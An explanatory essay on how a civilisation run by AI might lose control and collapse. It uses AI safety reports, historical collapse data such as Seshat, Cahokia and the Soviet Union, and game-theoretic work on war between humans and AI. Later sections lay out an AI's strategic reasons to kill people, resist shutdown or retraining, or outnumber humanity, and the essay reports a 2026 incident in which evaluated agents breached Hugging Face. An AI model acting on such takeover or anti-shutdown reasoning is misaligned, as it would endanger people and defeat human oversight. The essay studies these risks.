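# How a civilisation run by AI might collapse: bloodshed, isolation or deliberate extinction

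## What it means to lose control of a society run by AI

In AI research, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The stakes would be highest in a civilisation that had handed AI systems its economy, infrastructure and government, so that they decided which power stations ran, which ships sailed and who received a pension. If people could no longer correct those systems, would the civilisation collapse, and what would cause any deaths?

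Loss of control, collapse and mass death can each happen without the others.

### Losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems act "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or impossible. General-purpose systems can perform a wide variety of tasks. A dictator's obedient AI police force would not meet this definition, however bad it might be for everybody else, because the dictator would control it.

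The 2026 edition uses the phrase "extremely costly" where the 2025 edition had "no clear path to regaining control", a wording that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes. The 2026 wording also covers cases where the path is clear but taking it would do too much harm. This could happen in a society run by AI if the systems that misbehave also balance the electricity grid. Engineers may know exactly how to shut them down, but also know that doing so will cut power to hospitals.

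Other bodies use looser definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the same 2025 paper quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, uses a similar test in the brief it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which is that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under either definition, a lapse that engineers fixed the same day might count, so the stricter definition better suits the fate of a whole civilisation.

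Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people might also release highly autonomous systems on purpose.

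An AI takeover is the most extreme form of active loss of control, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of those who built them. The cause usually proposed is a misaligned AI, one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. This conflict can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

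Disempowerment, the broader notion, means that people lose the ability to steer their society, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover would disempower people all at once, but they could also lose control gradually, by handing decisions to AI for convenience over years.

Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control requires AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A civilisation run by AI already provides nearly all of that opportunity, because its AI systems work inside the power grid and the banks, with authority to act there. It remains uncertain whether they are able to defeat human control and whether they are disposed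 to try.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that irreversible loss of control over some AI systems need not be catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more pessimistic about cases where people cannot regain control. It says that extinction is not inevitable, but that the likely outcomes range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity and last indefinitely. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

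### Collapse, extinction and ways of dying

"Collapse" has a fairly exact meaning in archaeology. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) writes that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means how many different parts a society has, such as ranks, occupations, trade and a central administration, and how closely they fit together. "Rapid" means within a few decades. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, which is why Tainter counts the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. Industrial society has easily lasted long enough to meet this condition, but a new order that AI systems built from nothing would not meet it if it fell apart after ten years.

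Tainter's signs of collapse include less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade, less flow of information and a smaller territory under one government. Population often falls when a society collapses, but deaths are a consequence of collapse and not one of these signs, so a society could in principle collapse without anyone dying.

Some researchers think this definition misses what is bad about collapse. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* points out that if collapse meant only the flattening of hierarchies, the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would qualify, yet most people would celebrate it. It proposes defining collapse instead as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs. The two definitions overlap, because Tainter also writes, in a line reproduced in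 MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, of the structure that provides services to the population failing or vanishing. People start to die when those services are water, food and medicine.

Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, so it would not be extinction, though it would almost certainly bring collapse. Extinction is deliberate when an agent intends it and carries it out.

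Bloodshed is killing by violence. Indirect deaths happen when people lose food, water, medicine or shelter, without anyone attacking them. If a shell kills the operator of a pumping station, that is bloodshed, and if a child nearby then dies from dirty water because the pumps have stopped, the child's death is indirect. Deaths from a deliberately released virus don't fit comfortably into either category, because the victims die of disease but someone has attacked them.

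A collapse without bloodshed is therefore not necessarily a gentle one. It may kill millions.

### Four invented cases

A society can lose control of the AI that runs it without collapsing. In a hypothetical country, AI systems set the budget, schedule the hospitals and balance the grid. Parliament votes to change the pension rules, but the systems keep paying pensions under the old ones. The people are disempowered because every plan to replace the systems involves a year without reliable electricity, which would do too much harm to accept. Meanwhile, the trains run, the shops are full and people live about as long as they used to. Trade, specialised work and central coordination continue, and nobody has died from the loss of control.

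Now suppose that the AI systems in charge of freight and electricity start putting their own data centres ahead of every other customer, and defeat every attempt to stop them. Cities go without power for weeks. Payments fail, ministries stop functioning, and within five years there is no functioning national government. A great many people die, mostly from cold, dirty water and lack of insulin, and few are killed by violence. The survivors farm the river valleys and trade with the next valley when the road is passable. This country has both lost control and collapsed, but its people are not extinct.

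A society run by AI can collapse while people still control the AI, so a collapse doesn't prove that they lost control. For example, a solar storm could burn out the large transformers across a continent. The AI systems there might do exactly what the engineers tell them, even switching themselves off to save fuel for the hospitals, and food deliveries could still stop. The provinces could then quarrel and separate, and a generation later most people could be subsistence farmers.

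In a final scenario, every human is dead and the mines, chip factories and power stations keep growing. Thousands of specialised AI systems under common direction make parts for one another, settle accounts and plan new sites.

It would be unfair to expect Tainter's definition of civilisation to settle whether civilisation in this last world has collapsed or passed to the machines, because he was writing about human societies, where an organisation cannot outlive all of its people. By his list of signs, nothing has collapsed, because there is more specialisation than before, more exchange of information, and a larger territory under one organisation. He also defines a civilisation as the cultural system of a complex society, which can disappear only when the complexity does. Read literally, that would make the machines' world a thriving civilisation.

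An older school of historians, including Arnold Toynbee and Oswald Spengler, does slightly better. These historians, whom Tainter criticises, saw the end of a civilisation as its transformation into a different one, with new art, literature and philosophy. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin objected that so much carries over from the old civilisation to the new that nobody can say when the old one died. Much would carry over here too, including the mathematics, the engineering and the power stations, but the end would be easy to date because human civilisation would have ended on the day the last person died.

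The most accurate description, then, is that human society ended and AI took over its economy, which did not collapse. What happens to the economy and what happens to people can also diverge long before humans are extinct. An AI-run economy that grew every year but stopped feeding people would have collapsed by the UBC definition but not by Tainter's. Tainter's definition is more useful for this subject because it separates what happens to the organisation from what happens to the people, and with AI in charge those may go in opposite directions.

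### Five routes to mass death

Writers on AI risk have described several ways people might die after losing control. AI systems and people might fight each other for power with weapons. In slow disempowerment, people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back, and may later find that the systems no longer provide for them. Isolation could kill people by cutting transport, trade or communication between places that depend on one another, so that a city that cannot feed itself goes hungry. Industry could also kill people as a side effect, if AI-run mines, factories and power plants expand until they use up or spoil what people need to live. In deliberate extinction, an AI sets out to kill everyone and succeeds.

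Whether present-day AI could start down any of these five paths is a separate question from how likely forecasters think each path is, and from whether any society in history has collapsed without bloodshed.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that current AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they failed on longer ones, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably copy themselves to new computers under real-world conditions, because they had trouble with steps such as the identity checks for renting cloud servers. But the researchers warned that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about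 every seven months since 2019.

Part of that assessment is already out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether AI can break into simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a route in for the models to find.

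AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the fictional company's research division. They started without any login credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, excluding one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

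The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or fighting back. One of Windows' defences against password theft was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence body, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or slip past a capable security team.

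Even with those allowances, it is hard to argue that AI agents cannot sustain long, adaptive work on their own. But the February judgement was about more than that. A loss of control would require AI systems to combine many abilities over long periods in the real world and to survive determined attempts to shut them down, and Zero Energy did not test this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, published in August, had described the existing evidence as concerning "specific component capabilities", not the power to cause full loss of control. The December result adds a formidable component, but it has no bearing on propensity because the models were following AISI's instructions.

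The more troubling evidence on propensity is an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in September that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, in a real system outside the laboratory. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, had named much the same three conditions in February as the prerequisites for losing control. The panel partly blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity and did not predict a severe loss of control. People stopped the agents, so the breach does not meet the strict definition, but the panel thinks this does not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents.

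## Can a civilisation collapse without bloodshed?

Tests of AI agents help show whether people could lose control of them, but not how a society would collapse afterwards. History is the best evidence on that, and a natural reading of it is that no civilisation collapses without bloodshed. If this were true, even slow disempowerment and isolation would end in fighting, and anyone preparing for an AI catastrophe would need to prepare for war.

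The claim that every collapse involves bloodshed is trivially true if any violent death counts, because every large society has murders. It is only worth arguing about if "bloodshed" means organised killing, or at least killing far above the society's usual rate. Even then, people who accept the claim may mean different things by it.

### What the claim could mean

A civilisation can collapse without bloodshed by Tainter's definition, since none of his signs of collapse involves killing. Someone might add violence to the definition and say that a society that breaks up peacefully has declined or dissolved, not collapsed. This would make the claim that collapse requires violence true but useless. If half a country's population died of cold and hunger with no fighting, the country would not count as having collapsed, though just as many people would be dead as if they had been killed.

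The claim is more interesting as a historical one, that every civilisation that collapsed did so amid large-scale killing. One clear counterexample would refute it. A weaker claim, that most collapses have been bloody, could be true despite several counterexamples, but supporting it would require counting how many collapses were bloody and how many were not.

The claim that a civilisation cannot collapse without bloodshed might also be a prediction about civilisations run by AI. Even if every past collapse had been bloody, that would not establish the prediction, because no past society handed its grain stores and its police to machines. Supporting it would take a reason to think that whatever made earlier collapses bloody would still apply.

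The historian Walter Scheidel makes a similar-sounding claim about economic inequality. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he argues that only violent shocks have ever greatly reduced it, and he names mass-mobilisation warfare, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemics. It doesn't follow that every collapse involves killing. Plague kills without human violence, so a reader could accept Scheidel's whole argument and still believe that a civilisation can collapse without bloodshed.

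### The argument from resistance

The case for expecting bloodshed runs roughly as follows:

1. When a society collapses, a great many people lose their power or their livelihood.
2. People resist such losses.
3. Resistance on that scale turns violent.
4. Therefore, societies do not collapse without violence.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold without exception, but premises that strong are not very plausible. If the premises are only tendencies, they support a much weaker conclusion. For example, if each premise held in four out of five collapses, independently of the others, all of them would hold in only about half of collapses.

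The premise about loss is safest for rulers, who lose their power almost by definition when their state collapses. It is less certain for everybody else. Farmers may eat better once they no longer have to support a palace, and Tainter argued that collapse can be a sensible way to economise when a complex society takes more from its members than it gives them. Sometimes the population even grows. According to Seshat, a databank of world history, the Zapotec state centred on Monte Albán in southern Mexico gave way between about 900 and 1000 CE to some 15 to 20 smaller polities, while the valley's population rose to its highest level yet. Rulers in the smaller centres gained the power that Monte Albán lost. The outcome was hardly peaceful, since they often fought one another, but they were competing for what the old state had left behind rather than resisting its fall.

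Those who do lose may not resist. They can move away or make terms with whoever is winning, or they may lose too slowly to notice. A collapse that Tainter calls "rapid" can take several decades. In that time, a potter might sell a little less each year, and the potter's grandchildren might become farmers who never expected anything else.

*State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024) lists reform, entrenchment and collapse among the possible outcomes when a state is in crisis. A society whose members resist effectively may therefore end up with a new constitution or a harsher king instead of collapsing. If so, this creates a selection effect, and the societies that collapse may disproportionately be those where people did not or could not resist.

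Mass resistance does not always turn violent, though these examples come from societies that did not collapse. In 494 BCE Rome's common people refused to march to war and walked out of the city, and the aristocrats, who could not manage without them, granted them their own magistrates. In 1906, after the Persian authorities violently suppressed protests, 12,000 men took sanctuary at the British embassy in Tehran and demanded a parliament, and the king agreed. Seshat's researchers classify the Persian case as a revolution without a civil war.

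Violence also needs an opponent within reach, which a drought does not provide, though hungry people can turn on each other. In the Wari Empire of Peru, which suffered droughts in the sixth and seventh centuries, Seshat's researchers infer that natural disasters led to more violence and warfare, which drove people out of the region. This premise is therefore plausible as a tendency.

The argument leaves out attack by outsiders, one of the oldest ways for a society to end in bloodshed. Seshat's account of the Hittite kingdom describes repeated invasions and the destruction of its capital around 1180 BCE, but no civil war or uprising. Cases like this support the claim about history but not the argument from resistance. They would support the prediction about AI only if an AI behaved like an invading army.

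### The Crisis Database

The Hittite and Wari records are in the Crisis Database, a part of Seshat that historians and social scientists built to avoid generalising from a few famous cases such as the fall of Rome. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) used it in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* to compare 168 crises in many parts of the world, in societies ranging from prehistoric to post-industrial.

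Historians suggested the cases, according to an earlier version of the paper (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024). Florian Jehn (2024) adds in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, a commentary on that version, that the team consulted experts, searched the literature and found 250 candidates, then dropped those with too little data. The team defines a crisis as a time of high stress, when unrest, institutional failure or instability seems to be rising compared with roughly the previous fifty years. A crisis need not end badly. The French Revolution counts, and so does the Meiji Restoration, after which Japan became stronger.

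For each crisis, researchers then marked every possible consequence on a list as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent or unknown. The list in *Data from: Navigating Polycrisis* (2023), a data file for a related paper, has thirteen entries, including epidemic, uprising, civil war, external conquest, fragmentation and the assassination of a ruler. In Seshat's key, the label "collapse" means population collapse, which is narrower than Tainter's notion, and "extermination" means extermination of the elite.

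Hoyer and colleagues found that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and concluded that there is no typical crisis. Knowing that a crisis brought an epidemic, for instance, is little help in guessing whether it also brought a civil war. This is evidence against the view that disasters occur together and always include violence. Jehn reports that around half of the crises involved some kind of civil war and only about 5% led to some kind of collapse.

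Jehn's figure is the share of *crises* with civil war, and most crises do not end in collapse, so it does not show that half of all collapses are bloody. The relevant figure is the share of *collapses* with organised killing, but only about eight of the 168 crises (5%) ended in collapse. With so few cases, an analysis could easily miss a fairly strong link between collapse and civil war.

Even if all eight collapses had been violent, they would fall far short of establishing that every collapse is bloody, though a single peaceful one would be enough to refute that claim. Suppose the eight are random draws from all the collapses that might have happened. If 31% of those were peaceful, the chance that all eight draws would be violent is 0.69^8, or about one in twenty.

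The public database has 169 records, and six of the first 50 list population collapse as present or inferred. Those 50 are not a random sample, because they seem to be sorted by their code for revolution. If Jehn's 5% refers to the same variable, about eight records in the whole database have a population collapse, and these six are most of them.

| Society | Crisis (CE) | Civil war | Uprising | External conquest |
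|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahokia | 1200–1250 | absent | absent | absent |
| Tiwanaku | 1000–1150 | unknown | unknown | absent |
| Hohokam | 1350–1450 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Classic Maya | 800–900 | unknown | unknown | inferred absent |
| Wari | 640–660 | inferred present | inferred present | absent |
| Illinois Confederation | 1718–1778 | present | present | present |

Of the six collapses, two were violent, and only Cahokia's is known to have involved none of these kinds of violence. Nobody knows whether the other three were violent, so it would be wrong to count them in either group.

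The codes also leave out a good deal of killing. Seshat's description of the Maya collapse lists warfare between cities among the generally accepted causes, but there is no column for it. The problem is worse in some records outside the table. For Spain during the Eighty Years' War, the researchers marked uprising, civil war, conquest, elite extermination and assassination all as absent, although their own description includes a revolt in the Netherlands, looted towns and wars against several countries. They did the same for the eastern Roman Empire between 540 and 554, when it was fighting the Goths in Italy. A row of absences therefore rules out certain kinds of violence, but does not show that the period was peaceful.

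Large-scale killing, on the other hand, is often not enough on its own to make a society collapse. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864. The Qing dynasty lasted nearly fifty years after it ended, and the database records a decline in population but no collapse.

### Cahokia

Cahokia, near modern St Louis, was the largest settlement north of Mexico in its day, with thousands of inhabitants and large earthen mounds. Its farming, public works and political organisation developed quickly from the eleventh century. By the end of the thirteenth century its people had left, and the site was not used again until the eighteenth.

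Seshat's researchers marked population decline and population collapse as present, and epidemics as unknown. They marked civil war, uprising, conquest, assassination, elite extermination and the break-up of the territory into smaller polities as absent. According to their description, people appear to have spread out into the countryside, and nobody knows exactly why it happened so quickly. The suggested causes are the strain of rapid growth on nearby resources, political stress, floods, droughts and possibly disease.

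If the record is right, not every collapse is bloody. A large settlement with monuments and a political hierarchy disappeared, and as far as the researchers can tell, no army or rebellion destroyed it.

But this evidence has limits. A "population collapse" in one place is a fall in the number of people living there, whether they died or moved ten miles away. At Cahokia, many seem to have moved. People also migrated from Tiwanaku, in the Andes, south into Chile, and the description explicitly denies that they "died out". Cahokia may have collapsed without bloodshed partly because there was no mass death. For a society run by AI, the more worrying possibility is that millions die, few of them by violence, and Cahokia is not an example of that.

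### The Soviet Union and the Indus cities

The Soviet Union is a better example, although it collapsed too late to be in the Crisis Database, whose cases mostly stop in the early twentieth century. It had nearly 290 million people, a huge army and a ruling party with much to lose. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, three protesters died in Moscow and the plotters gave up within days. In December the union dissolved into fifteen countries.

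Most of the Soviet population never saw combat, but there was serious fighting at the edges of the union, in Nagorno-Karabakh, Tajikistan, Georgia, Moldova and later Chechnya. Most estimates put the deaths in these wars at more than 100,000. The civil war that followed the fall of the tsars was far bloodier, with 7 to 12 million casualties by Seshat's estimate.

Many of them still died early. Tamara Men and colleagues, in *Russian mortality trends for 1991–2001* (2003), estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 rates. Men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1991 and 1994. Heart disease and alcohol account for much of this. Some of the deaths would probably have happened without the break-up, because Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had kept heavy drinkers alive through the late 1980s. But even a fraction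 of the total would far exceed the number killed in the wars.

Russia's homicide rate also roughly doubled between 1991 and 1994, to more than 30 per 100,000 people, which meant about 25,000 additional killings a year. This was far above the society's usual rate, so the Soviet collapse was not bloodless by the looser standard set out earlier, even though nobody organised the killings. There was no general war, and violence was a minor cause of the extra deaths.

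Some would deny that the end of the Soviet Union was a collapse. Central planning and much of the trade between republics disappeared, and the territory under one government shrank, as Tainter's definition requires. But Russia and the other new states kept their schools, ministries, armies and power stations. It seems most accurate to say that a state and its economic system collapsed but the civilisation did not, so the case can't by itself refute the claim about civilisations.

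The Soviet collapse weakens the argument from resistance, because the people best placed to fight for the old order often had something to gain from its end. Leaders of the republics became leaders of countries, and many managers came to own the factories they had run. These incentives did not guarantee peace. Yugoslavia, another communist federation, broke up in the same years, and its wars killed more than 100,000 people out of a population of about 23 million.

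The cities of the Indus valley, in what is now Pakistan and north-western India, are a purer case of a civilisation ending. From about 1900 BCE people left Harappa, Mohenjo-daro and the other large cities for smaller settlements, many of them further east. They stopped using their writing and standard weights, and long-distance trade shrank. A weakening monsoon was probably one of the causes.

Archaeologists once thought this collapse was a bloodbath. In the 1940s Mortimer Wheeler blamed invaders for a massacre at Mohenjo-daro, based on a few dozen skeletons found lying in streets and houses. George Dales refuted this theory in *The Mythical Massacre at Mohenjo-daro* (1964), showing that the skeletons did not all date from the same period and that there were no signs of a battle or a destroyed city. For a time, many scholars went to the other extreme and saw the Indus people as unusually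 peaceful.

The bones don't support that either. Gwen Robbins Schug and colleagues, in *A Peaceful Realm?* (2012), examined skulls from three burial areas at Harappa and found injuries from blows, which were more common in some communities than in others. In later work they concluded that both infectious disease and violence between people had increased as the city declined. A fractured skull is evidence of an assault, which the victim survived if the bone has healed. So the skeletons point to a harsher and more dangerous society, but they aren't evidence that war or conquest brought it down. Of the three cases, the Indus cities come closest to the collapse of a whole civilisation without organised bloodshed, but the evidence doesn't support a collapse without any violence.

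### Missing evidence and empty land

Defenders of the claim can reply that Cahokia and the Indus cities look peaceful only because so little is known about them. The people of Cahokia left no writing, nobody can read the Indus script, and archaeologists may never find the traces of a massacre in a field. Some evidence also suggests that Cahokia's inhabitants feared attack. In the late twelfth century they built a log palisade with bastions around the centre of the town, and they later rebuilt it several times.

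The word "absent" in the database doesn't settle whether a collapse was bloodless. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) puts a few crises in a single group because either none of the severe outcomes happened or the available sources don't attest any. Cahokia's coders marked uprising as absent but revolution as unknown, although the project defines a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government by force through mass mobilisation. If nobody knows whether that happened, it is hard to be sure that there was no uprising. Still, "absent" must mean more than "unknown". The coders marked epidemics at Cahokia and civil war at Tiwanaku as unknown, so they evidently thought that the case against a civil war was stronger at Cahokia.

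Gaps in the evidence also hide peaceful endings. Seshat's researchers identify crises partly by looking for "major revolts, civil violence, and institutional reform", so they are less likely to notice a town that emptied quietly over sixty years. Written sources can exaggerate too. The researchers warn that later writers on the fall of Egypt's Old Kingdom had ideological reasons to overstate the chaos before the kings restored order. If defenders of the claim that civilisations collapse violently dismiss Cahokia because its record is thin, they must also give up the violent collapses with equally thin records, including Wari, where the coders only inferred the civil war. Their claim would then cover only a small number of well-documented societies.

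The objection about land is harder to answer. The people of Cahokia could farm somewhere else, and so, for the most part, could those of Tiwanaku and the Indus cities. In better-documented cases, Rome and England both eased their troubles at home by sending part of their population abroad, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. Severe crises in the past also stayed within particular regions, as *From Regions to the World*, a comparative history, notes, so people usually had somewhere to go.

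The inhabitants of a modern city of ten million people can't leave and live by farming, because most don't know how to farm and the good land already has owners. If AI systems ran the whole world's economy and failed everywhere at once, there would be no unaffected country to flee to. The peaceful collapses of the past are therefore weaker evidence about the future than they appear, because they may have depended on people being able to leave.

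The argument from resistance still fails, because being unable to leave makes violence more likely but not certain. People may be too weak or too poorly organised to fight, or there may be nobody within reach whose defeat would bring back the food. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, many of them unable to afford to leave the island, and the one rebellion of those years was tiny.

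### What is left of the claim

Collapse often brings organised violence, and probably does so more often when people have nowhere to go, though nobody can give a reliable percentage. It is probably false that every collapse in history brought organised violence. The Indus cities and Cahokia are the most likely exceptions, but neither record is good enough to be certain.

The prediction about AI is weaker, at least as a claim about what must happen, because it assumes that people would know they were losing control, have the means to fight, and have an opponent they could reach. A society run by AI might lack any of these. In that case, treating fighting as the warning sign could be dangerous. Judging by the Soviet figures, a government that did so would have missed most of the deaths.

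## Would an AI have to fight to take power?

People who are losing control of AI may have no way to fight, but the AI might attack them anyway. Even if it had no desire for anyone to die, it might kill people to gain or keep power, as a bank robber might shoot a guard to get the money. Whether it did so would depend on how well killing worked compared with bribery, persuasion or waiting.

### What force would gain

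An AI might have to fight because its owners could shut it down or retrain it if its aims conflicted with theirs, and either would stop it from achieving its aims. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a company would have strong reasons to do this even if the system were only slightly misaligned, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The company would keep the whole benefit of the shutdown, but the risk of retaliation would fall on everyone whom the AI expected to take the company's side, possibly all of humanity. A company might therefore start a fight that most people would have wanted to avoid.

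A limited attack is dangerous for the side that launches it. An AI that killed one chief executive and then stopped would face the government next. Salib and Goldstein conclude that either side, if it attacks at all, should try to disable the other permanently. For the AI, that could mean killing people, though not necessarily everyone.

Even after winning, an AI could still face a threat from the people who survived. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that if people have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, they could build another that might match the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to destroy humanity than to guard against this forever.

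Ryan Greenblatt gives similar reasons in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Killing large numbers of people may raise the chance that a takeover succeeds, or help an AI with an incomplete hold on power keep it. He adds that failed attempts can also kill many people without gaining the AI anything. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass death.

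All this makes violence useful, but not necessarily the best choice. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, it is rational for an AI to seek a takeover only if its incentives favour one overall. An AI that attacks and fails may lose everything, including what it could have achieved by behaving well.

### Numbers instead of bodies

The case for violence also assumes that an AI could win. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without bodies or superhuman intelligence, because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody.

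Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036, developers build an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. By the estimates he uses, the computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their numbers might soon reach billions. If the AI arrived earlier, there would be fewer copies at the start.

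Karnofsky thinks that unplugging the servers would make a takeover harder for the AIs but wouldn't stop them. They could recruit people to hold property for them, and they might already be operating robots and weapons that people had put in their charge for ordinary economic reasons. Others object that the AIs of rival companies and governments would keep one another in check, but Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other against humans.

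That answer assumes that AIs would "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", but he doesn't defend this assumption in the essay. Copies of a single system with a single aim might do so, but the AIs of competing firms could be in as much danger from each other as from people. The number of copies is also a poor measure of their strength, because they would need electricity, cooling and spare parts. As long as people supplied these, the AIs could not kill them all without endangering themselves. This would protect people less in a society run by AI, because the more of its power stations and repair work it had automated, the less its AI systems would need people.

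### Why both sides should prefer a deal

Even an AI that could win might do better not to fight. Political scientists have long wondered why states go to war when war is so wasteful. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to a risky and destructive war, because they can share what the war would have destroyed. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than simply a pursuit of victory.

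Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Suppose that humans and an AI both want the same stock of resources, and that a war would destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the original stock from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% of the stock, and humans the rest, is therefore better for both sides than war.

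More generally, let *a* be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, *h* the humans' estimate of theirs, and *d* the share that war would destroy. The AI will accept no less than *a*(1 − *d*), and the humans no less than *h*(1 − *d*). A deal is possible only if these two demands add up to no more than the whole stock, or (*a* + *h*)(1 − *d*) ≤ 1. If the two sides agree about the odds, *a* + *h* = 1 and there is always room for a deal. If both are optimistic, there may be none, as these cases with *d* = 20% show:

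| AI's estimate of its chance | Humans' estimate of theirs | Least the AI accepts | Least humans accept | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% | barely |
| 70% | 70% | 56% | 56% | no |
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 80% | no |

These calculations include only resources. People who would rather be poor than dead will accept less than the table implies, which makes a deal easier to reach but also makes extortion easier. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that weak AI systems might kill many people by carrying out threats to make humans back down.

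Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Another possible reason is that they can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a holy site, though *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that they could draw lots for it. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really about trust. This makes sense, because the loser of the draw could still go to war.

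### Why people and AI might fight anyway

Goldstein thinks both of Fearon's problems would be worse between humans and AI than between two human states. States can count each other's tanks and remember who won last time, but humans and AI have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and both have reason to bluff. Goldstein expects humans in particular to be overconfident, because many will assume AI can only ever be a docile tool. They would then put their chance of winning at 100%, as in the last row of the table.

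Trust is the harder problem, because AI keeps getting stronger. Suppose that the AI would have a 20% chance of winning a war today but an 80% chance in five years, and that a war would still destroy 20% of the resources. If they fought now, humans could expect 64% of the resources and the AI 16%. Both would do better with a permanent split of 70% for humans and 30% for the AI, but nothing would hold the AI to that split once it was stronger. In five years it could insist on at least 64%, leaving humans no more than 36%. If most of what matters to humans lies beyond those five years, they have a reason to attack at once, even if both sides know all the odds.

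The humans have a reason to start this war, while the AI would do better to wait, unless it expected an attack and thought that striking first would help. Goldstein compares the humans' motive with Israel's in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop a rival from growing stronger. He adds that sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual growth, which rational parties may be able to manage by bargaining as they go.

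Some of the concessions most worth bargaining over would shift the balance of power between people and an AI. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, and letting the AI improve itself would leave people weaker by comparison. Compromise on such terms is unusually difficult because the side that gives way is then less able to enforce the rest of the agreement.

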